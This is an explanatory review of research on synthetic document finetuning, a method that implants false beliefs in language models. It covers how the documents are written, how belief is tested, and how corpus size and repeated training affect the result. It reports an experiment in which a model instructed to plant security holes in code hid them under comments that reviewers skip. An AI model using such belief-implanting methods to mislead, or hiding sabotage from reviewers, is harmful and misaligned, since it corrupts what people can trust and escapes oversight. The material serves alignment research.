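# How corpus size, repeated training and model size affect beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

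## How synthetic documents implant a belief, and how the belief is measured

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a large language model treats as true. Researchers choose a claim, usually a false one, and have a language model write thousands of texts that take the claim for granted. They then train the target model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in those texts. This is the same objective used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. Afterwards, the target model tends to answer questions and solve problems as if the claim were true.

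Safety researchers have several uses for implanted beliefs. For example, they can give a model a false belief about its own situation to study misbehaviour, or replace its knowledge of how to make dangerous substances with false recipes. These uses require robust beliefs, and producing documents takes time and money. So it matters how many different documents are needed to implant a belief, whether training repeatedly on a smaller set works as well, and whether larger models adopt false beliefs more or less readily.

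Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, described the method and a set of tests. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) extended both. Wang and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Belief strength therefore means how consistently the model answers and acts as if the claim were true on a specified test.

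### From one claim to a training corpus

Both studies taught models that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, instead of the usual 350°F.

1. The researchers supply a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter.
2. They reduce the context to a set of key facts. The oven temperature is one, the frozen butter another.
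3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally mention it. For the oven temperature, a catering-school textbook or a newspaper food column would do.
4. The model expands each type into specific document ideas, for instance a column on why home-made sponges come out pale.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It criticises and revises each document, removing unfilled placeholders and any slip that states the true fact.
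7. The researchers train the target model on the finished corpus.

The universe context can already answer questions that an isolated false claim would leave open, such as whether the year would have a different length if gravity followed a different law. It also gives the documents supporting reasons that they can repeat. Slocum and colleagues print a sample from a variant of the pipeline that generates chats instead of documents. In it, the assistant calls 450°F an established protocol, says it gives a dark crust and an even rise, and cites a well-known baking textbook in support.

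It is now less clear how much the revision step contributes. Wang and colleagues originally reported that some claims could not be implanted without it. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts sometimes contradicted that context, and revision was correcting those contradictions. Without the bug, the benefit is more modest. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helps, while a second leaves belief unchanged or slightly weaker. This matters when counting documents, because a document that contradicts the universe context may weaken the belief it is counted as supporting.

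Slocum and colleagues train on equal numbers of synthetic documents and ordinary web pages, and they begin each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model does not learn to predict. Both measures reduce salience, the tendency of a finetuned model to bring up the claim where it does not belong. They train with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

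### Documents, tokens, epochs and steps

Unique documents are the different texts in the corpus, regardless of how many times the model trains on each one. An epoch is one full pass through the corpus. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The open models that Slocum and colleagues compare range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues order their Claude models by capability, which is a less precise measure.

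During training a model takes in a batch of documents, adjusts its weights once, and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment is a step. Two formulas follow:

steps = unique documents × epochs ÷ documents per batch

tokens seen = unique documents × epochs × tokens per document

In the standard run of Slocum and colleagues, the corpus has 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. One epoch over these documents takes 5,000 steps with 8 documents per batch. If the 40,000 web pages are also processed in batches of 8, the whole run takes 10,000 steps. Generating the synthetic documents costs about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

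Cutting the number of documents without adding epochs also shortens training, which makes the result hard to interpret. One epoch over 2,000 documents takes only 250 steps, so a weak belief could be due to the smaller stock of texts or the shorter training. To separate the two, a compute-controlled run goes through the 2,000 documents 20 times, which takes the same 5,000 steps as before. Neither formula includes model size, so a small and a large model can take the same steps over the same tokens, though each step requires more computation in the large one.

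Document counts from different studies are not directly comparable because document length varies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) follows the same pipeline and trains on roughly 4,600 documents per universe context, or about 10 million tokens. That is about a ninth as many documents as in the standard run but half as many tokens, because the average document is more than four times as long.

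### How implausible the claim is

Some claims are harder to implant than others, depending on their prior, the probability that the model gave the claim before finetuning. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four plausibility categories that roughly track this prior, with nine claims in the egregious category and five in each of the others.

| Category | Example | What the model has to overcome |
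|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in its training data contradicts the claim |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that tells against the claim on inspection |
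| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. The cake claim counts as egregious because recipes that bake cakes at 350°F are very common.

These categories are rules of thumb, and claims in the same category can differ in how plausible they are. Wang and colleagues had no subtle category, and the four claims in their egregious group include one that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are and another that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. A model surely has more reason to reject the first. For the category after the cutoff, the researchers picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and taught the models that those events had not happened. Models that hadn't been trained on the documents often already found the false version more likely, so a high score in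 this category may owe little to the documents.

### Three tests, and why they disagree

Wang and colleagues generate their tests from a pair of universe contexts, one for the false claim and one for the truth it is meant to replace. Later work reuses three of these tests.

In the open-ended belief test, the model answers a question about the subject, such as how to bake a sponge cake, and a second language model judges which of the two worlds the answer fits. In the multiple-choice test, the model chooses between the true answer and the implanted one. In the stricter context comparison, it reads both universe contexts in full and has to reason about which is more likely to be true. The 2025 blog post calls these last two tests MCQ Distinguish and Generative Distinguish. A fourth test is a quiz whose four options need not include the truth. Its answers were easy to guess from the wording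 of the questions, and models that had not been trained on the synthetic documents beat chance on it.

The score on each of the three tests is the implanted belief rate, the share of scored responses that agree with the implanted claim and not with the original belief. On the open-ended test, the researchers discard answers that the judge calls ambiguous. Models also decline to answer some questions about events because, they say, the event falls after their cutoff. Wang and colleagues saw this in around 20% of cases with finetuned models and 50% with models that had not been finetuned. A rate of 90% can therefore mean that a model agreed with the implanted claim on well under 90% of the questions.

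A model can appear to hold an implanted belief on one test but not on another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents falsely stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The finetuned model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but in the context comparison it recognised that the law was false.

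The two tests challenge the implanted claim to different degrees. A physics problem requires a formula, and the documents have made one easy to recall. Nothing in the question suggests that it might be wrong. The prompt for the context comparison states that one of two accounts is false, describes the true one in detail, and gives the model room to reason. The other physics the model learned in pretraining can then serve as evidence against the inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues found the same difference in Llama 3.3 70B, the open Meta model they used for most of their experiments. It used the inverse-cube law in problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

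A low score on the strict test does not make the claim inert, however. In another experiment Wang and colleagues instructed a model to plant security holes in code, having first taught it that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it. The model's score on the context comparison was near zero, and it still sometimes used such comments to hide its work. (Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so the experiment says little about the advantages of finetuning.)

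The opposite failure occurred in early experiments described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where models reliably gave the implanted answer to direct questions but often did not act on it in tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) accordingly classifies all three tests as direct elicitation and adds separate measures of generality and robustness, taken from Slocum and colleagues. To test the generality of the cake belief, Slocum and colleagues give the model indirectly related tasks. They ask it to write software for a smart oven, advise on heat safety in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, and check whether the answer reflects the 450°F figure. To test robustness, they tell the model to doubt what it learned or have another model argue with it over several turns.

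### When a test runs out of room

A score cannot rise above 100%, and this distorts any curve of belief against training. For example, if a fixed amount of extra training always multiplies the odds of the implanted answer by eight, a model that starts at 50% reaches 89% after one such amount, 98.5% after two and 99.8% after three. The third amount multiplies the odds as much as the first but raises the score by only 1.3 points, which is too little to notice on a 40-question test, where each answer is worth 2.5 points.

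A score is saturated when it is so close to the ceiling that more training cannot visibly raise it. A belief may therefore still be growing stronger when its score on an easy test is flat, and only a harder test can detect the change. Slocum and colleagues describe their open-ended scores as near saturation when they compare models of different sizes. The same pattern appears when they vary the number of documents. The more plausible claims score high on the two easier tests by 10,000 documents, while scores on the context comparison keep rising. A similar problem occurs near the floor. If a model rejects an egregious claim in nearly every comparison, training may be weakening its resistance for some time before the score changes.

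### Belief or role-play

More fundamentally, the tests may not measure belief at all. An independent replication of the April 2025 study trained Llama 3.3 70B for three epochs on 10,000 documents supporting the claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. The method broadly worked. But in a control, the model without finetuning was prompted to pretend that the claim was true, and it scored 100% on all four of the original tests, well above the finetuned model. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also included a warning that the model had just learned something false, or the true account.

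Finetuning could teach a model to play along with a claim without believing it, and researchers who adjust their methods to raise belief scores might select for this. Nobody told the finetuned model to pretend, which is some reason to take its answers to direct questions at face value, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. The concern matters less for comparisons between corpus sizes. If a score rises as documents are added, the model has become more disposed to answer in line with the claim, whether it believes the claim or is playing along.

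Slocum and colleagues ran a similar control and got a different result. Their model instructed to pretend did well on the open-ended and multiple-choice tests but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas finetuned models mostly kept to the false claims. The two findings are hard to reconcile because the instructions to pretend were nearly identical, though the choice of claims may explain the difference. In a second comparison, which used questions where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model largely dropped the claim. The finetuned models kept to it much more often for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, which is decent evidence against mere role-play in those two categories. In the replication, a similar test used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and no version of the model, including the finetuned one, endorsed drinking it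 at a high rate. Too little training or inconsistent documents could explain that result as easily as a lack of belief.

Examining a model's internal activity only partly helps to measure belief. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most implanted claims as true, but they did the same for claims that a model had merely received in a persuasive prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, accept that behaviour alone cannot separate believing a claim from having learned to follow it. They count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the model's intermediate layers while it answers. In a model finetuned on a claim, these words were rare when that claim came up and far more common for false claims it had not been trained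 on.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, even though the claim is false. After training, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when the prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was weaker for beliefs that would harm the user.

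## How belief grows with the number of documents

Wang et al. and Slocum et al. each trained copies of a model on corpora of different sizes, scored each copy on the belief tests, and found that more documents produce stronger belief. Slocum et al. also report roughly how many documents it takes for a belief to appear, and which scores were still rising at the largest corpus they tried.

### Corpora of 10,000 to 80,000 documents

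Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents for one epoch, though their corpora ranged from 10,000 to 80,000. Training on more documents increased belief in every model they tried. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model R1 Distill 70B, so the effect is probably not limited to one developer's models.

Scores at a given corpus size are harder to compare between those models. OpenAI's finetuning service trains a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so the researchers presented each document as the assistant's reply to a user who had typed a short tag. This format implanted beliefs more strongly and damaged the model's other abilities more. If a GPT model reached a given score with fewer documents than Llama, the training format alone could explain the difference.

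Wang and colleagues' text gives only the direction of the effect. According to the later study, even their smallest corpora were large enough for most beliefs to appear, so the result provides little information about the minimum size needed. Their runs usually made one pass through the corpus, so larger corpora also meant longer training, which may account for some of the gain.

### Corpora of 500 to 40,000 documents

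Slocum and colleagues trained on much smaller corpora of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The table below scales the figures for the standard run down to the smaller corpora, assuming one epoch and a generation cost proportional to the number of documents. The step counts exclude the ordinary web pages in the training mix.

| Documents | Tokens | Steps | Cost with Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cost with GPT-4.1 Nano |
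|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 million | about 60 | $1 | $0.20 |
| 2,000 | 1 million | 250 | $4 | $0.80 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 1,250 | $20 | $4 |
| 40,000 | 20 million | 5,000 | $80 | $16 |

Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or between 1 million and 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more.

This range is the gap between two neighbouring corpus sizes that were tested. A claim that takes hold at 2,500 documents and one that takes hold at 9,500 would give the same result, with little belief at 2,000 and clear belief at 10,000. With Haiku as the writer, 2,500 documents would cost $5 and 9,500 would cost $19. Slocum and colleagues also set no threshold score for when a belief has emerged. The range is a fair guide to the order of magnitude, but it is not evidence of a tipping point.

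### Where the returns flatten

The answer depends on the claim and on the test.

| Type of claim | Open-ended and multiple-choice tests | Context comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehoods, and events before the cutoff | High by 10,000 documents | Still rising up to 40,000 |
| Egregious falsehoods | Still rising up to 40,000 | Still rising up to 40,000 |

For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, scores on the two easier tests are close to the maximum with 10,000 documents. They may have levelled off well before that, since no corpus between 2,000 and 10,000 documents was tested. Someone who only needs a model to answer ordinary questions in line with such a claim will gain little from using more than 10,000.

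The context comparison matters more if the model will later come across evidence for the truth. Wang and colleagues expect this in realistic uses, where an agent working on a long task might receive information that points to the true fact, reason about it, and drop the implanted belief. The context comparison most closely matches that situation, and the gains on it continued up to 40,000 documents, even for plausible claims. A flat score on the easier tests is therefore a poor reason to stop adding documents to a corpus for such an agent.

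Scores for egregious claims were still rising at 40,000 documents on the easier tests too. One such claim, that human reviewers ignore code under a certain kind of comment, scored 80% on the open-ended test after training on the full corpus, which leaves room for improvement. Wang and colleagues got a near-zero score for the same idea on the stricter context comparison, which suggests even more room there.

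*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, the honey replication, trained a model for three epochs on 10,000 documents. The model scored between 48% and 78% on the four original tests, up from almost zero on nearly all of them. The claim that honey spoils quickly is probably about as implausible as the egregious claims, and belief in it seems to have been only partway through its rise with that many documents, even with the extra epochs.

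Slocum and colleagues do not discuss in their written results how belief in events after the cutoff grows with the number of documents. The documents may contribute little to high scores for those events anyway.

Belief scores can keep rising with corpus size even as each added document contributes much less. Suppose a score gains 10 points with every fourfold increase in documents. Going from 2,500 to 10,000 takes 7,500 new documents, and the next 10 points take another 30,000, so each new document contributes a quarter as much as before. Slocum and colleagues increased their corpus by a factor of four or five each time, so continued improvement up to 40,000 documents is compatible with steeply falling returns per document.

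### What each increase costs

Quadrupling the corpus adds three times its original cost. Going from 500 to 2,000 documents adds $3 with Haiku or $0.60 with Nano. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 adds $60 or $12. Another fourfold increase, to 160,000, would add $240 or $48, but neither study used that many documents.

The choice of model to write the documents affects the cost more than quadrupling the corpus does. 40,000 documents from Nano cost $16, which is less than 10,000 from Haiku. The cheaper option is only worthwhile if Nano follows the universe context as closely as Haiku does. Slocum and colleagues used Haiku for most of their experiments.

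These costs are small for a single claim but add up over many. Generating 40,000 documents for each of the 24 claims would cost $1,920 with Haiku. If the 15 claims outside the egregious category had only 10,000 documents each, the total would fall to $1,020. Judging by the sweep, this reduction would barely change belief on the easier tests but would lower it somewhat on the context comparison.

More documents also cost more to train on. In a single-epoch run, four times as many documents take four times as many steps, and on a 70-billion-parameter model those steps may well cost more than generating the documents.

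### What four corpus sizes leave open

Slocum and colleagues report ranges and do not fit a curve to their results. An ordinary S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness), so fitting one to their four scores would leave no data to check the fit against. The results are compatible with either a sharp jump somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents or a gradual climb across that range.

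Averaging over claims makes it harder to tell whether belief in each one grows gradually or abruptly. If belief in each claim jumped at a different corpus size, one at 3,000 documents and another at 30,000, the average would still rise gradually. The paper also tests few claims, and several of its side experiments use only two per category, so one claim that is unusually hard to implant could shift the result for a whole category.

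Other models may also need more than 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline by testing versions on Llama 3.3 70B, the sweep's main model, and it had the highest belief scores of the open models they compared. They don't know whether this model takes on implanted beliefs easily or whether they had fitted the method to it.

There is some evidence that more documents also strengthen belief in a much smaller model. For an analysis of internal activity, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and combined the three belief tests into one score. Training on fewer documents lowered that score. The researchers left out the standard recipe's tag and web pages, so the experiment does not show whether the small model needs as many documents as Llama.

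The sweep also doesn't show what happens beyond 40,000 documents. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 80,000 but give no figure for the gain from doubling the number of documents. *Shallow Beliefs*, a later paper, includes a corpus of about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as the largest corpus in the sweep. It has no smaller corpus on the same claims, so there is no way to tell whether the additional text helped.

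Testing checkpoints from a single training run could give a finer curve, with twenty points where Slocum and colleagues have four. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, recommend testing the model at several checkpoints during training, partly to see whether a larger corpus might help. In a single-epoch run, a checkpoint saved after 10,000 documents has trained on exactly those 10,000. It differs slightly from the final model of a 10,000-document run, because the size of the weight adjustments usually shrinks towards the end of training.

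### Sweeps from 2026 across many claims

In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of documents while trying to build a single model that would accept any claim placed in its prompt, so that researchers would not have to finetune a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims and put each document's claim in a tag before it. Then they put a claim the model had never trained on in the same tag and checked whether the model acted on it.

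To find out how many documents a model needs to believe a claim, the experiment trained models on 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each of 40 false claims. The test used 80 new claims, with eight responses per claim. The stricter score in the last column excludes responses in which the model names the prompt as its source.

| Documents per training claim | Total documents | Acts on the new claim | Acts on it without citing the prompt |
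|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 40 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 400 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 57% | 32% |

(In their text, Sutradhar and Roger give 8% as the stricter score for one document per claim. Their table gives 21% and assigns the 8% to the original model.)

They conclude that using more than about 100 documents per claim did not help. The last increase in documents raised the looser score by one point and the stricter score by four. With 640 responses per model, each score has a standard error of about two points, or more if responses about the same claim tend to agree, so neither gain is clearly real. A single document per claim, or 40 documents in all, produced about half of the total rise in each score.

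A plateau at 100 documents is consistent with the 2,000 to 10,000 that Slocum and colleagues found. In this experiment the claim is in the model's prompt, so training only has to teach the model to treat the contents of the tag as established fact. In the earlier sweep the documents are the model's only source for the claim, and they have to overcome whatever it learned in pretraining. For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained ordinary single-claim models on 10,000 documents each.

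Their other sweep has finer steps. It keeps 100 documents per claim and increases the number of claims from 100 to 10,000 across nine sizes, so the largest corpus has a million documents. On simple questions about new claims, the stricter score was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, the rise was roughly log-linear, with about 10 points added for each tenfold increase in claims.

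At that rate, the score would reach 100% after slightly more than one further tenfold increase, so the trend must flatten soon. The same trend appeared, with lower scores, on false claims from two public datasets. The number of training steps grew along with the number of claims, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the variety of claims alone. Even so, the two sweeps suggest that once a model has about 100 documents on each claim, adding documents about new claims helps more than adding documents about the old ones, at least for teaching it to trust the tag. This experiment does not show whether belief in a single implanted claim grows log-linearly with the number of documents about it.

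### Documents or tokens

Slocum and colleagues use both documents and tokens to give the range in which belief emerges. The two counts rise together in their sweep, so it can't show whether belief depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. The distinction matters to anyone who writes longer documents, because 5 million tokens is only 2,500 documents at 2,000 tokens each.

When Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real news articles, they matched the two corpora by token count rather than document count, because the articles were about twice as long on average.

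In initial tests for *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, the researchers noticed good recall of the implanted facts after about one million tokens. The study's standard corpus has 1,000 documents of about 2,000 tokens each, so one million tokens would be about 500 documents if those in the tests were equally long. That is well below the range that Slocum and colleagues found in number of documents, but at the bottom of it in number of tokens.

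The comparison is rough because the models differ, and recalling a fact when asked about it is easier than defending it against the true account. The universe contexts in *Propensities Please* also contain only one or two key facts, whereas the cake world has at least four. The standard pipeline writes documents for each key fact, so a corpus of 40,000 documents for a context with eight key facts would have only about 5,000 for each. Tokens per key fact is therefore a plausible unit for comparing corpora. *Propensities Please* reports that the exact training settings matter little as long as tokens per fact and the total change in the weights stay the same.

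Højmark and Scheurer likewise got good results from longer documents. Their standard corpus has about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens, and contains about as many tokens in total as the 40,000 documents of Slocum and colleagues. But they think it plausible that shorter documents would have made the corpus more diverse.

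## Whether repeating documents can replace writing new ones

Training again on an existing corpus takes compute but no further writing. How well this substitutes for writing new documents depends on the comparison. One comparison adds epochs to a fixed corpus, which makes training longer, and measures how much the extra steps strengthen the belief. The other fixes the amount of training, so that more epochs mean fewer unique documents, and measures how much this weakens the belief.

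### More epochs over the same corpus

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B for different numbers of epochs. Scores on all their belief tests, including the context comparison, rose with every increase in epochs. So belief was still growing at the end of the single epoch they usually use, but they don't say how large the gains were.

The extra epochs also added training steps, so the result does not show that repeating documents works as well as adding new ones. Testing that would require comparing two epochs over 40,000 documents with one epoch over 80,000, which take the same number of steps. For someone who already has 40,000 documents, a second epoch is cheaper to try, because the training would cost the same either way and another 40,000 documents from Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost $80.

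### Fewer documents with the same amount of training

Slocum and colleagues tested this with compute-controlled runs on 40,000, 10,000 and 2,000 unique documents.

| Unique documents | Epochs | Unique tokens | Steps | Writing cost with Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 | 20 million | 5,000 | $80 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5 million | 5,000 | $20 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 million | 5,000 | $4 |

Belief in the more plausible claims held up when the corpus shrank, but belief in egregious claims weakened. The text includes scores for only one claim, that reviewers ignore code under certain comments. Its score on the open-ended test fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000.

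In the earlier single-epoch sweep, the run on 2,000 documents lasted only 250 steps. With 5,000 steps, the same number of documents produces about as much belief in plausible claims as 40,000 do. If the model only weakly believed a plausible claim after one pass over 2,000 documents, the main reason was probably too little training rather than too few documents.

For the claim about code comments, the number of documents matters even when the amount of training is the same. Both runs took 5,000 steps, but the one with a twentieth as many documents scored 30 points lower. On a test of 40 questions, a drop that large would be about three standard errors, so chance variation in the answers is an unlikely explanation. But this is one claim in one model, and another training run might give a different gap. Slocum and colleagues also don't report this claim's score after one pass over 2,000 documents,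 so it is unclear how much the 19 repeats helped.

The result for plausible claims may partly arise because scores on the two easier tests were already near the maximum, which could hide a modest weakening of the beliefs. The context comparison would be more likely to detect this weakening, but the written results do not give separate results for each test. A smaller corpus may also be less varied, which matters more for indirectly related tasks than for direct questions.

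Repeating documents could save $76 per claim with Haiku. For all 24 claims, a researcher could write 40,000 documents for each of the nine egregious ones and 2,000 for each of the others. That would reduce the writing cost from $1,920 to $780, but training would take just as long. Alternatively, the researcher could spend the original $80 per claim on 2,000 documents from a stronger model, at 4 cents each instead of 0.2 cents. This might help if the stronger model contradicts the universe context less often.

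### Apollo Research's sweep

Højmark and Scheurer, who use synthetic documents at Apollo Research to test model behaviour, got a result more favourable to repetition. They fixed the total at about 20.5 million tokens and trained for 1, 3, 5 or 7 epochs. In several experiments, 3 epochs gave the best recall and the best change in behaviour on their target tasks.

Documents were about 2,100 tokens long, so the 3-epoch run had about 3,200 unique documents and the 7-epoch run had about 1,400. Even the 7-epoch run had 2.9 million unique tokens, nearly three times as many as the 20-epoch run of Slocum and colleagues. Apollo's sweep therefore provides little evidence about the heavy repetition that weakened belief in the claim about code comments.

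The two studies are most similar at 3 epochs of 6.8 million unique tokens and 4 epochs of 5 million. In these runs, Apollo saw an improvement over a single epoch, while Slocum and colleagues report only that results for plausible claims did not get worse.

- **Document length.** A document of 2,100 tokens can contain more facts and more supporting detail than one of 500. A model may absorb less of it in one reading and gain more from the next. Neither study varied length and epochs together.
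- **Models.** Apollo mainly used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, mostly with one epoch, which may have left less for repetition to improve.
- **Outcomes.** Apollo's main difficulty was that models could state a fact when asked but did not use it in a task. To make the fact more salient, they dropped the tag at the start of each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues kept both, and they measured whether the model sided with the false claim. Repetition could make a claim come to mind more readily without making it any harder to argue against.
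- **Chance.** Apollo published no scores or curves for the sweep. If all four settings were equally good, 3 epochs would still come out best in about a quarter of experiments. Doing so in "several" experiments, out of an unstated number, is weak evidence for an optimum at 3. It is better evidence that training three times on a third of the documents does little harm.

The difference in outcomes seems the most likely explanation, because Apollo changed other parts of the recipe for the same purpose. Researchers could test this directly by running Apollo's schedule on egregious claims and scoring the models on the context comparison.

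Training for a single epoch is still common in 2026. Sutradhar and Roger did so for their single-claim models, as did *Propensities Please*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same pipeline, also uses one epoch. Researchers have little need to repeat documents when they can generate as many as this pipeline does. It asks for 75 document types for each of 11 key facts and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas, and then writes one to ten documents per idea.

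### Repeated data in pretraining

Researchers have studied repetition much more in pretraining, where developers expect to run short of good text. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models and measured their loss, the error in predicting held-out text. With compute fixed, repeating data for up to four epochs (passes over the data) lowered loss nearly as much as using fresh data. The loss of their 8.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. The benefit of further repetition fell steeply after about 16 epochs.

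They summarised this with a formula in which each further repeat is worth less than the one before. With their fitted constant of about 15, and with documents in place of tokens, it becomes:

effective documents = unique documents × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(epochs − 1) ÷ 15))]

By this formula, four epochs over 10,000 documents are equivalent to about 37,000 new ones, and 20 epochs over 2,000 are equivalent to about 23,500. A cut from 40,000 effective documents to 23,500 should barely change the scores of claims that level off by 10,000, but should lower the scores of claims that are still rising at 40,000. This roughly matches the compute-controlled runs. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula's constant comes from models trained from scratch on ordinary text.

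The formula can represent repeats that add nothing but not repeats that do damage, and heavy repetition does eventually raise the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the particulars of its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to other text. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens, so it is largest for large models trained on small corpora. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

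*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly against runs on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when the training budget was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it was 300. When every model trained on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

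Those limits do not carry over to synthetic document finetuning. Chai and Xiong's formula for the extra loss from repetition is:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a million tokens for 20 epochs, z is about 1.3 million and the formula predicts an extra loss of more than 70,000 bits per byte. Guessing every byte at random would give a loss of only 8. The formula describes models trained from scratch on the repeated corpus, whereas a model being finetuned can already predict text well, and LoRA leaves its original weights unchanged. The four-epoch limit in pretraining is therefore no reason to expect problems after four epochs of finetuning.

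Two findings about how to repeat data are easier to apply to implanted beliefs. Chai and Xiong found that showing the same portion of data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole corpus before repeating anything. Training on a small corpus of synthetic documents should therefore use full, shuffled epochs. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows mathematically for a simple linear model, and experimentally for language models, that a larger dataset can be repeated for more epochs before the benefit runs out. If that holds for implanted beliefs, 20 epochs would be less wasteful with 10,000 documents than with 2,000.

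### Repetition against newly generated text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, 2026) made a comparison closer to the choice between repeating documents and writing new ones. They trained a model to write a new document related to a given one, and used it to expand a limited pretraining corpus. The baseline, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times, for a total of 200 billion tokens. A second model trained on the same total, but repeated the real text only 12.5 times and made up the other 75 billion tokens with synthetic text, used once. A third trained on 200 billion tokens of unique real text.

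The baseline, trained on text repeated 20 times, answered 47.7% of questions correctly on average. Synthetic text raised this by 2.3 points, and unique real text raised it by 5.5. New synthetic documents therefore recovered about 42% of the accuracy lost to repetition, even though about 15% of them contained factual errors.

The gap is wider in studies that finetune a model on specific facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on material from a set of Wikipedia articles, then asked it obscure questions about those articles.

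| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| The original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study texts that the model wrote for itself | 66.3% |

Judging by this table, repetition is a poor substitute for new text, but 2,000 synthetic documents repeated 20 times worked well for plausible claims. The results probably differ because the synthetic documents already vary in wording before any repetition. A Wikipedia article may state an obscure fact only once, so every repeat presents it in the same words. If a universe context has four key facts, for example, 2,000 synthetic documents about it present each fact in about 500 different documents. The model may therefore get most of the benefit of rewording in the first epoch.

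If this account is right, repetition should also begin to fail for plausible claims when the corpus is small enough. A run with 20 documents and 2,000 epochs would also take 5,000 steps, but it would resemble the repeated articles more than the synthetic corpora. The smallest corpus in the compute-controlled runs had 2,000 documents, so the size at which repetition begins to fail is unknown.

Randomly changing some of the input tokens may make each repeat more useful without requiring new documents. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replaced a random selection of input tokens with other tokens in every epoch, so the model never saw exactly the same input twice, but still had to predict the original text. Across four sets of documents, this raised the average accuracy of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 17.6% with ordinary training to 27.7%. On documents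 about invented companies, a variant of the method reached 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on paraphrases containing nine times as much text. Combining token replacement with paraphrases worked best.

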